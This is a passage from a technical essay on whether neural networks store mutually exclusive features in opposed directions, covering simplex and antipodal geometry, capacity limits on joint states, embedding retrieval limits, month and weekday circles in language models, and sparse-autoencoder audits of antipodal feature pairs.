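But if the biases add up to more than zero, at least one of them is positive, and that feature gets a false reading on the empty input, as in the earlier example with biases of 0.2. Within the band, the two readings add up to b₁ + b₂, so both can be 1 only if the biases add up to 2.

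A negative bias makes the joint state harder to read, but the state is impossible only when the directions are exactly opposite. With a bias of −0.1 and an angle of 170°, an activation halfway between the two directions reads as both features if its length exceeds about 1.15. The sum of the two directions has a length of only 0.17. When both features are present at full strength, each reading is 1 + cos θ − 0.1, which is positive only when the angle θ is less than about 154°. So between 154° and 180°, some activations read as both features, but the activation the network computes for an input with both features reads as neither.

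### Exclusive sets with more than two members

Twelve months or thirty languages can't all point in opposite directions. The limit follows from the fact that a squared length is never negative. For n directions of length 1,

|w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ|² = n + (sum of the cosines over all ordered pairs) ≥ 0

The average cosine between pairs of n feature directions is at least −1/(n − 1), no matter how many dimensions the layer has. For twelve months, the average can't be lower than about −0.09, or an angle of about 95°.

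The most evenly opposed arrangement is a regular simplex, in which every cosine equals −1/(n − 1). Two features form an antipodal pair, three form an equilateral triangle in a plane and four form a tetrahedron in space. In general, the arrangement takes up n − 1 dimensions. If two features in it are fully present, each has the reading

1 − 1/(n − 1)

If k of the n features are present, each of them has a reading of (n − k)/(n − 1). The absent features have negative readings, which the ReLU sets to zero. Only the state with all n features present is lost entirely, because the directions add up to zero.

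| Size of set | Angle between any two | Reading of each when two are added | On/off patterns that the simplex can't produce | Patterns that exclusivity rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | 120° | 0.5 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 4 | 109.5° | 0.67 | 1 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| 10 | 96.4° | 0.89 | 1 of 1,024 | 1,013 of 1,024 |

The geometry matches exclusivity perfectly for two features but hardly at all for ten. Arranging ten features as a simplex also takes nine dimensions, only one fewer than giving each feature its own, while arranging them as antipodal pairs takes five.

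A negative bias can suppress full-strength pairs. For ten features, a bias of −0.89 reduces both readings of a full-strength pair to zero, while a single full-strength feature still reads 0.11. However, the bias also hides any single feature weaker than 0.89, and a longer activation in the pair's direction would still read as a pair.

Multi-label image classifiers suggest that simplex geometry leaves room for joint states in practice too. *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss* (2023) reports that last-layer activations for single-label images cluster around one point per label, and that these points form a simplex. Activations for images with several labels cluster around a scaled average of the points for those labels. An image of a bird and a boat therefore has its own place in the layer, even though the directions for "bird" and "boat" are partly opposed.

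In m dimensions, at most m + 1 feature directions can all oppose one another, meaning that every pair has a negative dot product. Montana State University's *Vectors with Mutually Obtuse Angles* explains that the limit in a plane is three because four directions, each more than 90° from the next, would need more than 360° around the origin.

The general proof in Fuglede (2014), *Hyperorthogonal family of vectors and the associated Gram matrix*, removes one dimension at a time. Choose one direction v of length 1 and project all the others onto the space perpendicular to it. The dot product of two projections is

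vᵢ · vⱼ − (vᵢ · v)(vⱼ · v)

Both factors in the last term are negative, so their product is positive, and subtracting it makes the dot product more negative. The projections therefore still have negative dot products with one another, in a space with one fewer dimension. After m − 1 such steps only a line is left, and a line contains at most two opposed directions. Adding the m − 1 directions chosen in those steps gives a maximum of m + 1.

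Allowing right angles raises the limit to the 2m directions mentioned earlier, arranged as m mutually perpendicular antipodal pairs. If two features point in exactly opposite directions, w and −w, every other feature must be perpendicular to both, because any other direction would have a positive dot product with one of them. Fuglede also covers the cases between the two limits, proving that any set of directions without positive dot products splits into groups that are perpendicular to one another, and that a group spanning r dimensions has at most r + 1 members. Four dimensions could hold five features as one simplex, six as two triangles, or eight as four antipodal pairs.

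A network could store ten mutually exclusive features as five antipodal pairs in five dimensions, with each feature opposite one other and perpendicular to the remaining eight. With small negative biases, each axis has three readable states, which gives 3⁵ = 243 patterns. Only 11 of them are permitted (one for each feature and one for "none"), so the layer could still represent 232 patterns that exclusivity rules out.

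### Compression removes joint states without any exclusivity

Missing joint states are not special to opposed features. Any layer with more features than dimensions has some on/off patterns that no activation produces.

With zero bias, each feature's readout divides the activation space into two halves, one where the feature is on and one where it is off. For features in a plane, the boundary is a line through the origin. Two such lines make four regions. A third line passes through two of the four and splits each, which makes six. Three on-off features have eight possible patterns, so two patterns have no region.

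The same argument works in any number of dimensions, because the boundaries that already exist cut each new boundary into regions of its own. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. For n features in m dimensions, the number of patterns is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, m−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula ignores activations that lie exactly on a boundary and assumes that any m of the directions are linearly independent.

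| Features | Dimensions | Patterns that some activation produces | All patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 5 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 5 | 10,072 | 1,048,576 |

When there are twice as many features as dimensions, exactly half of the patterns remain. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, therefore proposed two patterns per adjustable weight as the natural capacity of a threshold unit. (Cover was counting the ways a unit can divide a set of points into two classes, which is the same problem with the points and the boundaries exchanged.)

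The directions determine which on/off patterns the layer can't represent, but not how many. Three features whose directions are spaced 120° apart can't all be on at once. If the directions are at 0°, 60° and 120° instead, the middle one is the sum of the outer two, so whenever both outer features are on, the middle one is on as well, even if nothing in the data links the three features.

Biases help only a little. They move the boundaries away from the origin, so three lines can divide a plane into seven regions instead of six, and four lines can make at most 11. In the example with nine readable patterns out of 16, two perpendicular antipodal pairs lost seven patterns. Any other arrangement of four features in a plane would have lost at least five, so compression alone accounts for most of the loss. The opposed arrangement is informative because the data never contain the patterns it loses.

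The remaining patterns also become harder to reach because each occupies a small share of the space. Cover and Efron show in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* that if the boundaries are random, each pattern's expected share is 1 divided by the number of remaining patterns. For 20 features in five dimensions, that is about one ten-thousandth.

### Label combinations that a classifier can't output

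When a network has to output several labels at once, missing patterns can make the correct answer impossible to output. In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) studied classifiers whose last layer has far fewer dimensions than there are labels. One classifier assigned codes for medical findings to clinical notes, choosing from 8,921 codes. With a 50-dimensional last layer, it could not output a certain set of seven codes for any input, although that set was the correct answer for a note in the test data. Because the seven codes do occur together, mutual exclusivity can't explain why the classifier could not output them.

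Grivas and colleagues checked each label combination with a linear program that searches for the largest ball of activations that produce the combination. They counted a combination as unreachable if the program found no ball larger than the solver's numerical precision. They also tested a biomedical abstract classifier with 20,000 labels and a photograph classifier with 8,933. All the combinations in the three test sets were reachable when the layer had more than 200 dimensions, but a large share were unreachable in narrower layers.

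A model can avoid losing these combinations. Grivas and colleagues prove that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to keep every combination of up to k active labels, no matter how many labels there are, so five dimensions can keep every pair among a million labels. Their construction places the labels along a curve made of sines and cosines, which for k = 1 is a circle in three-dimensional space. The circle of exclusive features that Gurnee and colleagues describe is essentially the same construction, with a bias in place of the third dimension.

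As the number of labels grows, the regions for some combinations shrink, so representing them takes more precision. When k was 3 or more, some regions became too small for a solver with a precision of 10⁻⁸ to find. Adding 16 random dimensions made the regions larger.

Bangachev and colleagues calculated how the achievable margin depends on the number of dimensions. They cite a proof that 2k + 1 dimensions are also necessary once there are at least 3k + 1 features. For pairs among 1,000 features, the margin they can guarantee in five dimensions is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, far too small for a network with any noise. The best margin possible in any number of dimensions is roughly 1/(2√k) when k is large, and reaching a margin of that order takes a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k). A layer with 1,000 dimensions can therefore represent an enormous number of small joint states at a useful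 margin, which makes it hard to argue that a wide layer must be unable to represent a particular pair.

### Search results that an embedding can't return

Embedding-based search engines have the same geometry. The engine turns each document and query into a vector and returns the documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's. A document's vector corresponds to a feature's readout, the query's vector to the activation, and a set of relevant documents to a joint state.

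*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many dimensions a search engine needs if each possible set of k documents must be returned by some query. It assumes that all vectors have length 1 and that each relevant document scores at least 0.2 higher than every irrelevant one. Queries that return different sets must then be at least 0.2 apart, and a sphere of a given dimension has room for only a limited number of such points. For a million documents, this argument gives a minimum of 12 dimensions for all pairs, 425 for all sets of 100 and 3,296 for all sets of 1,000.

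They also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents about what people like and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?". Each query has two correct answers. The embedding models they tested, with up to 4,096 dimensions, struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents among their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 documents, the best embedding model placed fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two.

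LIMIT is weak evidence that the geometry makes these answers impossible. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model to compute them, 12 dimensions were enough for the version with 46 documents. The models had far more dimensions and still failed. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two later studies that attribute most of LIMIT's difficulty to other causes, such as failures of learning. It also reports that on realistic benchmarks, embedding models often perform far below what their document vectors would allow.

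Even directly adjusted vectors can fall short of the geometric limit. Weller and colleagues needed more than 18 dimensions to return every pair from 100 documents, although five are enough in principle. The choice of loss function explains at least some of the gap. Bangachev and colleagues found that a sigmoid loss, which scores each query–document match separately, needed far fewer dimensions than the InfoNCE loss that Weller and colleagues used. A network may therefore fail to represent a joint state because training did not find a suitable arrangement, even though the network had enough dimensions for one.

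### Other readouts

So far, we have assumed that each feature is read out along its own direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, drop this assumption and give each feature one vector for writing it into the layer and another for reading it out. Interference then depends on the angle between one feature's readout vector and another feature's written direction, so two features' written directions can be far from perpendicular even when interference is low.

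When the angle θ between w₁ and w₂ is not 0° or 180°, each feature can have a readout that is perpendicular to the other feature's direction and has a dot product of 1 with its own. Neither feature then affects the other's readout, and the activation w₁ + w₂ reads as (1, 1). But each readout has length 1/sin θ and multiplies any noise along its own direction by that factor, which is 1.15 at 120°, 5.8 at 170° and about 50 for the toy pair with a cosine of −0.9998.

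In a simplex, the feature directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every feature leaves the activation unchanged. If no value is negative and at least one feature is absent, a nonlinear decoder can still recover every value exactly by choosing the solution whose smallest value is zero. For three features at 120°, it decodes w₁ + w₂ as (1, 1, 0), whereas the ordinary readouts give (0.5, 0.5, 0). With two features, assuming that at least one is absent means assuming that they are mutually exclusive, so the decoder returns (0, 0) for (1, 1).

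The difference between decoders grows with the number of features that are active at once. As Garg and colleagues note, earlier work on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, showed that if at most k of m features are active, a nonlinear decoder can recover all of them from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). They show that linear readouts need roughly k² times a logarithm. Adding a bias and an activation function to each linear readout doesn't help much. The k² requirement is consistent with the result that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough, because Grivas and colleagues let the activation for each combination of features be any vector, while Garg and colleagues require it to be the sum of the active features' directions.

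Their bound for linear readouts also covers the worst case, in which every combination of k features must be readable. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough to make any one combination chosen in advance readable with high probability. A layer can therefore fail the worst-case test even when nearly all of the combinations that occur in it are readable.

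### Other layers and token positions

Opposed directions don't rule out the joint state if the network stores the combination separately. Suppose French has direction w, German has direction −w, and an earlier layer detects bilingual texts and gives them a perpendicular direction, u. A bilingual text then has activation w − w + u = u. Later neurons with zero bias could read French along w + u and German along −w + u.

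| Text | Activation | French reading | German reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither language | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French only | w | 1 | 0 |
| German only | −w | 0 | 1 |
| Both | u | 1 | 1 |

All four states are now readable. A researcher who compared only the French and German directions would find a cosine of −1 and might wrongly conclude that the network can't represent both languages at once. The arrangement uses two dimensions for two languages, so it saves no space unless u is also useful for something else.

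The earlier layer has to distinguish bilingual text from English text before the two directions cancel. Once both texts have the same activation, no later layer can use that activation alone to tell them apart. A later layer can still get the information by another route, such as a connection that skips the compressed layer.

A language model can often represent two opposed features at different positions in the text. It computes a separate activation vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and an operation called attention copies information between positions. If a contract has a French paragraph followed by a German one, the vectors at the French tokens can represent French and those at the German tokens can represent German. No single vector has to represent both, and a later layer can use attention to retrieve information from each.

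Using several vectors can greatly increase the number of joint states a model can handle. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) constructs sets of queries and documents for which a search engine with one vector per text would need vectors of exponential size, while an engine with several vectors per text needs only polynomial size. On LIMIT, a model that kept one vector per token did much better than the single-vector models but was still far from solving the test. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries in the smaller version correctly when it read them together with all 46 documents.

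## Do trained models place mutually exclusive features in opposed directions?

In the toy experiments, the researchers chose which features occurred together. In real text, two features can exclude each other in one respect and occur together in another. It can't be both January and July, but an article that mentions one often mentions the other. Anyone who predicts that trained models place mutually exclusive features in opposed directions has to say which of these relationships should determine the directions.

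### Twelve artificial months

Prieto and colleagues studied twelve month-like features, which are on-off variables in artificial data. The generator makes each sample by picking a month at random, then turning each feature on with a probability that falls with its distance from that month around the calendar. At the default settings, about four months are on in an average sample. Neighbouring months are both on in about 25% of samples, and months half a year apart in 0.5%. Two independent features of the same frequency would both be on in 13%.

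They trained autoencoders of different widths on these data, some with a ReLU in the decoder and some fully linear. The linear ones kept the data's leading principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and the first two of these place the months on a circle. The narrowest ReLU networks arranged the months in the same circle. Neighbouring months on the circle have positive dot products, so April raises the readings of March and May. Prieto and colleagues call this *constructive interference*, and it helps because those months are probably present too.

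As described earlier, wider ReLU networks placed anticorrelated months in opposite directions, and the widest, with twelve dimensions, gave each month its own dimension. The opposed pairs appeared at six dimensions, probably because that is the fewest that can hold twelve features as opposed pairs perpendicular to each other. Networks trained on data arranged as a figure of eight or a sphere made a similar switch, from copying the data's shape to using the ReLU to filter out interference.

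The choice of partners fits the selection reading, and the return to right angles fits the compression account. But the twelve-dimensional result doesn't show what would happen to strictly exclusive features. Months half a year apart still coincide in about one sample in 200, and opposed directions would cause errors on those samples, so the loss is lower with right angles even for the most anticorrelated months. Strictly exclusive features never coincide, so opposed directions wouldn't cause these errors.

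### Month names in Wikipedia text

In the larger experiment, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They treated each of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, as an on-off feature. Each sample is a "bag of words" that records which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, ignoring order and repetition. They trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder on this data, with about 1.6 million training samples and 180,000 validation samples.

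The month names had cyclic correlations. January, for example, appeared more often with February and December than with August. The months formed a circle in the first two principal components, both in the data and in the month directions that a network with 1,000 hidden dimensions learned. None of those directions were perpendicular, yet a decoder without a ReLU recovered 98% of the months' variance.

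Seasonal words had directions similar to those of the months they occur with. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its reading was about 0.2 instead of 1, and words such as "December" helped raise it toward 1. Other words improved the reading of "Christmas" in 81% of the validation samples that contained it. When all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled, so some months must lower its reading.

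Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, encourages this kind of sharing. If 10,000 features each have a direction of length 1, their total squared length is 10,000, whereas projecting them all onto 1,000 shared dimensions gives a total of only 1,000.

As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the month directions moved towards right angles to one another and the circle faded. The first ten Roman numerals kept their ordered layout at widths where the months had already lost theirs, so features do not all stop sharing dimensions at the same width. In a network with 800 dimensions, 522 of the most frequent words passed a test for linear recovery, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU. The days of the week also formed a circle with a second collection of web text, and the months formed one in a two-layer transformer.

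### Exclusive as answers, correlated as words

Months are mutually exclusive answers to "which month is it?", but their names tend to appear together in text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) compared how often two words appear in the same stretch of text with how often they would by chance. For months, the result depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The curve they use to describe this falls with distance but stays above chance even for months half a year apart.

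They prove that word embeddings (one learned vector per word) trained on such statistics will place the months on a loop. The predicted shape closely matched both Wikipedia embeddings and the internal representations of a large language model. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including those among musical chords.

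The months still formed a circle in the right order after Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics. They computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, and the dot products between the months' embeddings closely matched the original statistics. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are more common in some seasons than others, so they indirectly link the months. Deleting the co-occurrences comes close to making month names mutually exclusive in the text, but their embeddings still reflected the contexts they share.

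Similarly, the vectors for two categories can be opposed along one axis and still have a slightly positive cosine overall. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. They found that words close together in the hierarchy share contexts more often than chance. By the curve they fitted, "bird" and "fish", which are both under "animal", should do so about 18% more often, and their embeddings should have a cosine of about 0.08. Yet the two words take opposite signs on one principal component, because that component captures how they differ. Nava and Wyart confirmed this kind of splitting in word2vec embeddings and in Gemma 2B's output vectors, which the model uses to score possible next words.

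In next-word prediction, any two words are mutually exclusive because only one can come next. If this kind of exclusivity produced opposed directions, every pair of output vectors would be opposed, and no model has enough dimensions for that. We would also expect the output vectors for month names to have something in common, because a model has to raise the probability of all of them after "in early".

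A prediction about opposed directions therefore has to specify the statistic it is based on. "January" and "July" can't both occupy the same word position in a text, but they can easily appear in the same paragraph, and a model that answers questions about dates may need to treat them as competing answers.

### Features that stand for values

Some geometry doesn't come from co-occurrence at all. Prieto and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of feature:

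- A *presence-coding* feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether a word is "cat". Such features need no particular arrangement, so any pattern among them comes from correlations in the data and a shortage of dimensions.
- A *value-coding* feature is a number that a linear readout can recover, such as a city's longitude. Plotting examples by these numbers gives a meaningful shape whether or not the network is short of dimensions.

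Prieto and colleagues demonstrated value-coding with 1,000 American cities. A network received two cities and had to predict the compass direction from one to the other. Each pair appeared only once across the training and validation data, so no two cities were correlated, but the network still learned a map. A linear probe trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy on the compass task fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when they kept only the coordinate directions, and to 22.4% when they removed those directions. Similarly, a network that added numbers modulo 113 learned a circle, and scored 94.0% with only the circle's directions and 3.1% without them.

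Seattle and Miami lie at opposite corners of such a map because of their geographic locations. The network has to subtract their coordinates, so this layout would be just as useful if the network had spare dimensions. Similarly, "hot" and "cold" might be opposed because a model tracks temperature. Opposed directions in a wide network can therefore be evidence that the model tracks a quantity, as well as evidence of mutual exclusivity.

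### The angle depends on the starting point

The angle between two feature directions also depends on the point from which the researcher measures them. Suppose a layer's average activations for English, French and German texts form an equilateral triangle.

| Starting point | Angle between French and German | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| English average | 60° | 0.5 |
| Average of all three languages | 120° | −0.5 |
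| Midpoint between French and German | 180° | −1 |

All three rows describe the same activations. The cosine measured from the layer's zero point could have yet another value, and it would be close to 1 if the triangle were small and far from zero.

Principal component plots normally subtract the average first, which makes the means of two equal-sized groups exact opposites whatever the model has learned. A probe that separates French from German has the same problem. Swapping the labels reverses its direction, so treating its two ends as the "French" and "German" directions guarantees a cosine of −1. Measuring each language against English texts avoids this, but both directions then include the shift away from English, which makes them look more alike.

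Subtracting an average can still be useful. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took web excerpts that ended in a weekday and made seven versions of each, one for every day. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for a single weekday had a scatter of about 0.65 of the radius of the weekday circle. Subtracting each excerpt's average over its seven versions reduced this to 0.23, because the preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together. The centred vectors show clearly how the days differ, but not whether the full vectors point in opposite directions.

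### Circles and polytopes in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found circles by grouping sparse autoencoder directions with high cosine similarity. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. In Mistral 7B, the days and months did too. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first measured overall intensity, so the full shape was more like a cone.

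This method is poorly suited to finding opposed features. Its simpler version links two directions only when their cosine exceeds a threshold, so it would normally put opposed directions in different groups. The weekday directions were similar partly because Engels and colleagues had selected them for similarity.

GPT-2 also shows that a model can have the geometry without the skill that geometry seems suited to. It correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", while Mistral 7B got 31 right.

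Gupta and colleagues tested how Llama-3.1-8B represents two candidate days at once, using prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activations stayed close to the direction of one day or the other on the circle, rather than lying between them as a mixture would, and moved towards the centre as the prompt made the day less certain. When the prompt made both days equally likely, the activations were 21–27% closer to the centre than when it specified one day. This pattern suggests that the days compete, and it appeared for neighbouring days as well as for days on opposite sides of the circle. Neighbouring days are only about 50° apart, so features can apparently compete without having opposed directions.

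*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) has the best-known result on categories. They estimated vectors for 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma, and later added LLaMA-3. They represent a category as a *polytope*, a solid whose corners are its members' vectors. For simple categories the polytope is a simplex, so "mammal", "bird", "reptile" and "fish" form a tetrahedron. They also report that the step from "animal" to "bird" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal".

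Even if this picture is exactly right, "bird" and "fish" need not be opposed. Writing a for the animal vector and r for each member's own step away from it,

bird · fish = (a + r₁) · (a + r₂) = |a|² + r₁ · r₂

The cosine is positive whenever the shared part outweighs the opposition between the two steps.

A more basic problem is that a simplex may not require related or mutually exclusive members. In conference slides on this work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) compare the cosines with those of shuffled vectors, which checks whether the cosines follow the WordNet hierarchy but not whether a simplex requires such members. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that five categories of randomly chosen, unrelated objects also formed simplices, and that the animal categories still formed polytopes when random numbers replaced Gemma's trained output vectors.

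Much of this follows from how Park and colleagues measure angles. They first *whiten* the space, rescaling it so that the output vectors vary equally in every direction, which tends to make vectors perpendicular. Random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The critique found that even "joy" and "sadness" were roughly perpendicular. The procedure could therefore hide real opposition, so its results are weak evidence for either view.

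*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the same angle measurement to languages in Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B. Three related languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. Similar languages also lie closer together, which is a more interesting finding because any three points that aren't in a line form a triangle. Exclusivity can't explain why similar languages are closer, because "entirely in German" excludes "entirely in Dutch" just as strictly as it excludes "entirely in French".

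### Opposed pairs in learned dictionaries

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of antipodal pairs in language models. Each entry in a sparse autoencoder has an encoder vector, which detects its feature, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Sun and colleagues compared each entry with every other entry, multiplied the cosine of the two encoder vectors by the cosine of the two decoder vectors, and took the highest product as the entry's score. Exact opposites score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Identical entries would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues found none.

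In Gemma 2 2B, most entries that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and less frequent entries tended to score lower. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 and with a different autoencoder design. We would expect almost the reverse from the toy models, which form antipodal pairs when features are sparse.

There are two entries because these autoencoders, as Zhu and colleagues point out, don't allow negative activations. The entries' opposite encoder vectors also make it hard for both to be active at once. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* describes this as splitting one feature into "two mutually exclusive units". So if two such entries are never active together, that isn't independent evidence that the model treats two properties as exclusive.

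The axes themselves seem to come from the model, not from the autoencoder's training. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the frequent entries from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, it learned almost no frequent entries. Removing the subspace of an equal number of less frequent entries had much less effect.

The two ends of an axis can mean different things in different texts. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate "casino facts" from "looking for a buyer" in one passage, and "healthcare" from "press conference" in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such axes may track which topic is currently active. On that interpretation, only one of the two topics can be active at any point in a text, although both can appear in the same text.

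Autoencoders can also miss antipodal pairs. In the toy network of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, one dictionary entry matched both members of a pair almost perfectly but activated for only one of them. A count of opposed entries can therefore be too low as well as too high.

Vision models also have some opposed pairs. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) compares a dictionary for the image model DINO with an ideal dictionary whose directions are spread as evenly as possible. It reports a small but significant number of nearly antipodal pairs in the DINO dictionary, including "left" and "right", and "white" and "black". Many of the pairs have opposite meanings, which random overlaps wouldn't explain. But features with opposite meanings can still occur in the same image, since a photograph can contain both white and black areas.

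*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) compares geometry with co-occurrence using the *phi coefficient*, the ordinary correlation between two on-off variables. Pairs of features with higher cosines had higher phi coefficients, and this pattern was clearer in layer 12 than in layer 0. The comparison used each feature's nearest neighbours, so it provides little evidence about opposed features.

Extending the comparison to exclusive features would be harder than it sounds. If two features never coincide and each is active with probability p, then

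phi = −p² / (p(1 − p)) = −p / (1 − p)

Phi is −1 for two mutually exclusive features that are each active half the time. If each is active on one token in a thousand, phi is about −0.001, almost the same as for independent features. Independent features that rare would be expected to coincide only once in a million tokens, so finding no coincidences in a sample that size is weak evidence of exclusivity. The ratio of observed to expected coincidences is more informative, but estimating it for rare features takes a lot of text.

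Antonyms are a poor substitute for mutually exclusive features, because they often appear in the same contexts and a word's full vector includes much more than the property on which the two words differ. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) tested 71 concepts and their antonyms in CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. The cosine between paired vectors averaged well above −1, with or without centring. Adding "not" to a word also produced a vector very similar to the original, more similar than real images are to their captions.

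### Results that would separate the two views

Networks with spare dimensions can distinguish the two views, because exclusive features in them don't need to be 180° apart to save space. The two experiments by Prieto and colleagues come closest to this test and favour compression, but their autoencoders only reconstruct the input, so the experiments can't test the use reading.

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so nobody can say when a layer has room for all of them. A researcher could instead train models of increasing width on the same text and follow the same pairs of features. If the compression account is right, the cosines of exclusive pairs should move towards zero as the models get wider. If opposition encodes exclusivity, those cosines should stay clearly below the cosines of independent pairs with similar frequencies and contexts. A fair test would require identifying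 each feature separately, without a two-way probe or a nonnegative dictionary, and measuring both relative to a baseline of texts that contain neither.

Even if the opposition persists, it could come from value-coding, so the researcher would also need to look for meaningful values between the two ends. Gupta and colleagues made a similar check on weekdays. If the weekday circle represented continuous time, "late on Monday" should lie much closer to Tuesday than "Monday" does. But clock times moved the weekday activations by at most 6.3° around the circle, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them by similar amounts to clock times.

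## What happens when researchers intervene on opposed features?

The angle between two feature directions doesn't show whether a network uses their opposition. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the network and record the downstream effects. *Ablation* removes a feature, and *steering* adds its direction to the activations. Both are harder to interpret for an opposed pair, because removing one feature moves the activations the same way as adding the other.

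### Reading and writing through a shared dictionary entry

Mohamed Bal's audit *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026) tested features with both interventions. Bal trained a toy network like that of Elhage and colleagues to compress 32 features into eight dimensions. Each feature was absent from 95% of inputs, and each had 10% less weight in the loss than the one before it. The network represented 22 features well and dropped the ten least important.

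Bal then trained two sparse autoencoders, each with 128 dictionary entries, on the hidden activations. One kept the four largest activations for each input. The other kept 13, which made it much worse at isolating single features. Bal matched each feature to the dictionary direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity and counted the feature as recovered if that similarity was at least 0.90.

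In the better autoencoder, all 22 features passed. For the ablation test, Bal fed in one feature at a time, set its matched entry to zero, and compared the drop in that feature's output with the average change in the other outputs. The median ratio was about 134, so most matches were very specific.

Two of the 22 matched entries never activated in 500 inputs that contained their feature, so setting them to zero changed nothing, even though they were nearly perfect matches, with absolute cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998.

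Both cases involved an antipodal pair. Features 1 and 8 had almost exactly opposite directions, and the same dictionary entry was the closest match for both. That entry pointed toward feature 1 and activated whenever feature 1 was present. When feature 8 was present, the encoder computed a negative number, which the autoencoder replaced with zero. Features 0 and 5 shared another entry in the same way.

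Steering still worked. When Bal set the first shared entry to a negative value, feature 8's output rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The ratio for feature 5 was 203.

| Input | Change to the shared entry | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | Set to zero | Feature 1's output falls |
| Feature 8 alone | Set to zero | None, because it was already zero |
| Feature 1 absent | Set to a positive value | Feature 1's output rises |
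| Feature 8 absent | Set to a negative value | Feature 8's output rises |

Bal calls such an entry *read-inert* for feature 8, because it can't detect the feature, but not *write-inert*, because it can still produce the feature.

A programming error had hidden this split. Bal's first steering code pushed every matched entry to a positive value, although the matching step had ignored signs. A test on a small model whose match had a negative sign revealed the mistake. The code pushed the feature the wrong way, the output ReLU removed the negative reading, and the measured effect was exactly zero. With the same code, feature 8 would have seemed impossible to steer. Bal changed the code to require a sign for each steered feature.

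The split is a property of the dictionary. The toy network has a separate readout for feature 8 and recovers the feature without difficulty. A signed autoencoder could detect both features with one entry. The steering test also used a negative activation, which this encoder cannot produce.

Bal concludes that better training wouldn't remove such failures, but the evidence is limited. The worse autoencoder had three similar cases, which brings the total to five, but two of the three involved the same feature pairs that failed in the better autoencoder. The third pair, features 2 and 4, caused no failure in the better autoencoder, which probably had a separate entry for each feature. The audit also tested only the closest entry for each feature, so it could have missed a second entry that detected feature 8 but pointed toward it with a slightly lower cosine.

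According to the paper's summary, up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 bar in the worse autoencoder had inert matches. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of the 22 matched entries never activated, but most of those matches fell short of 0.90. In the later run, 18 features passed and three had inert matches. All these results come from one toy network, and Bal never tested inputs that activated both members of a pair.

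### Steering and ablation in language models

Bal also audited a published sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 small. Nobody has a list of that model's true features, so Bal chose 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and cartography, and wrote eight prompts with and eight prompts without each concept. Bal used the difference between the two average activations as the concept's direction.

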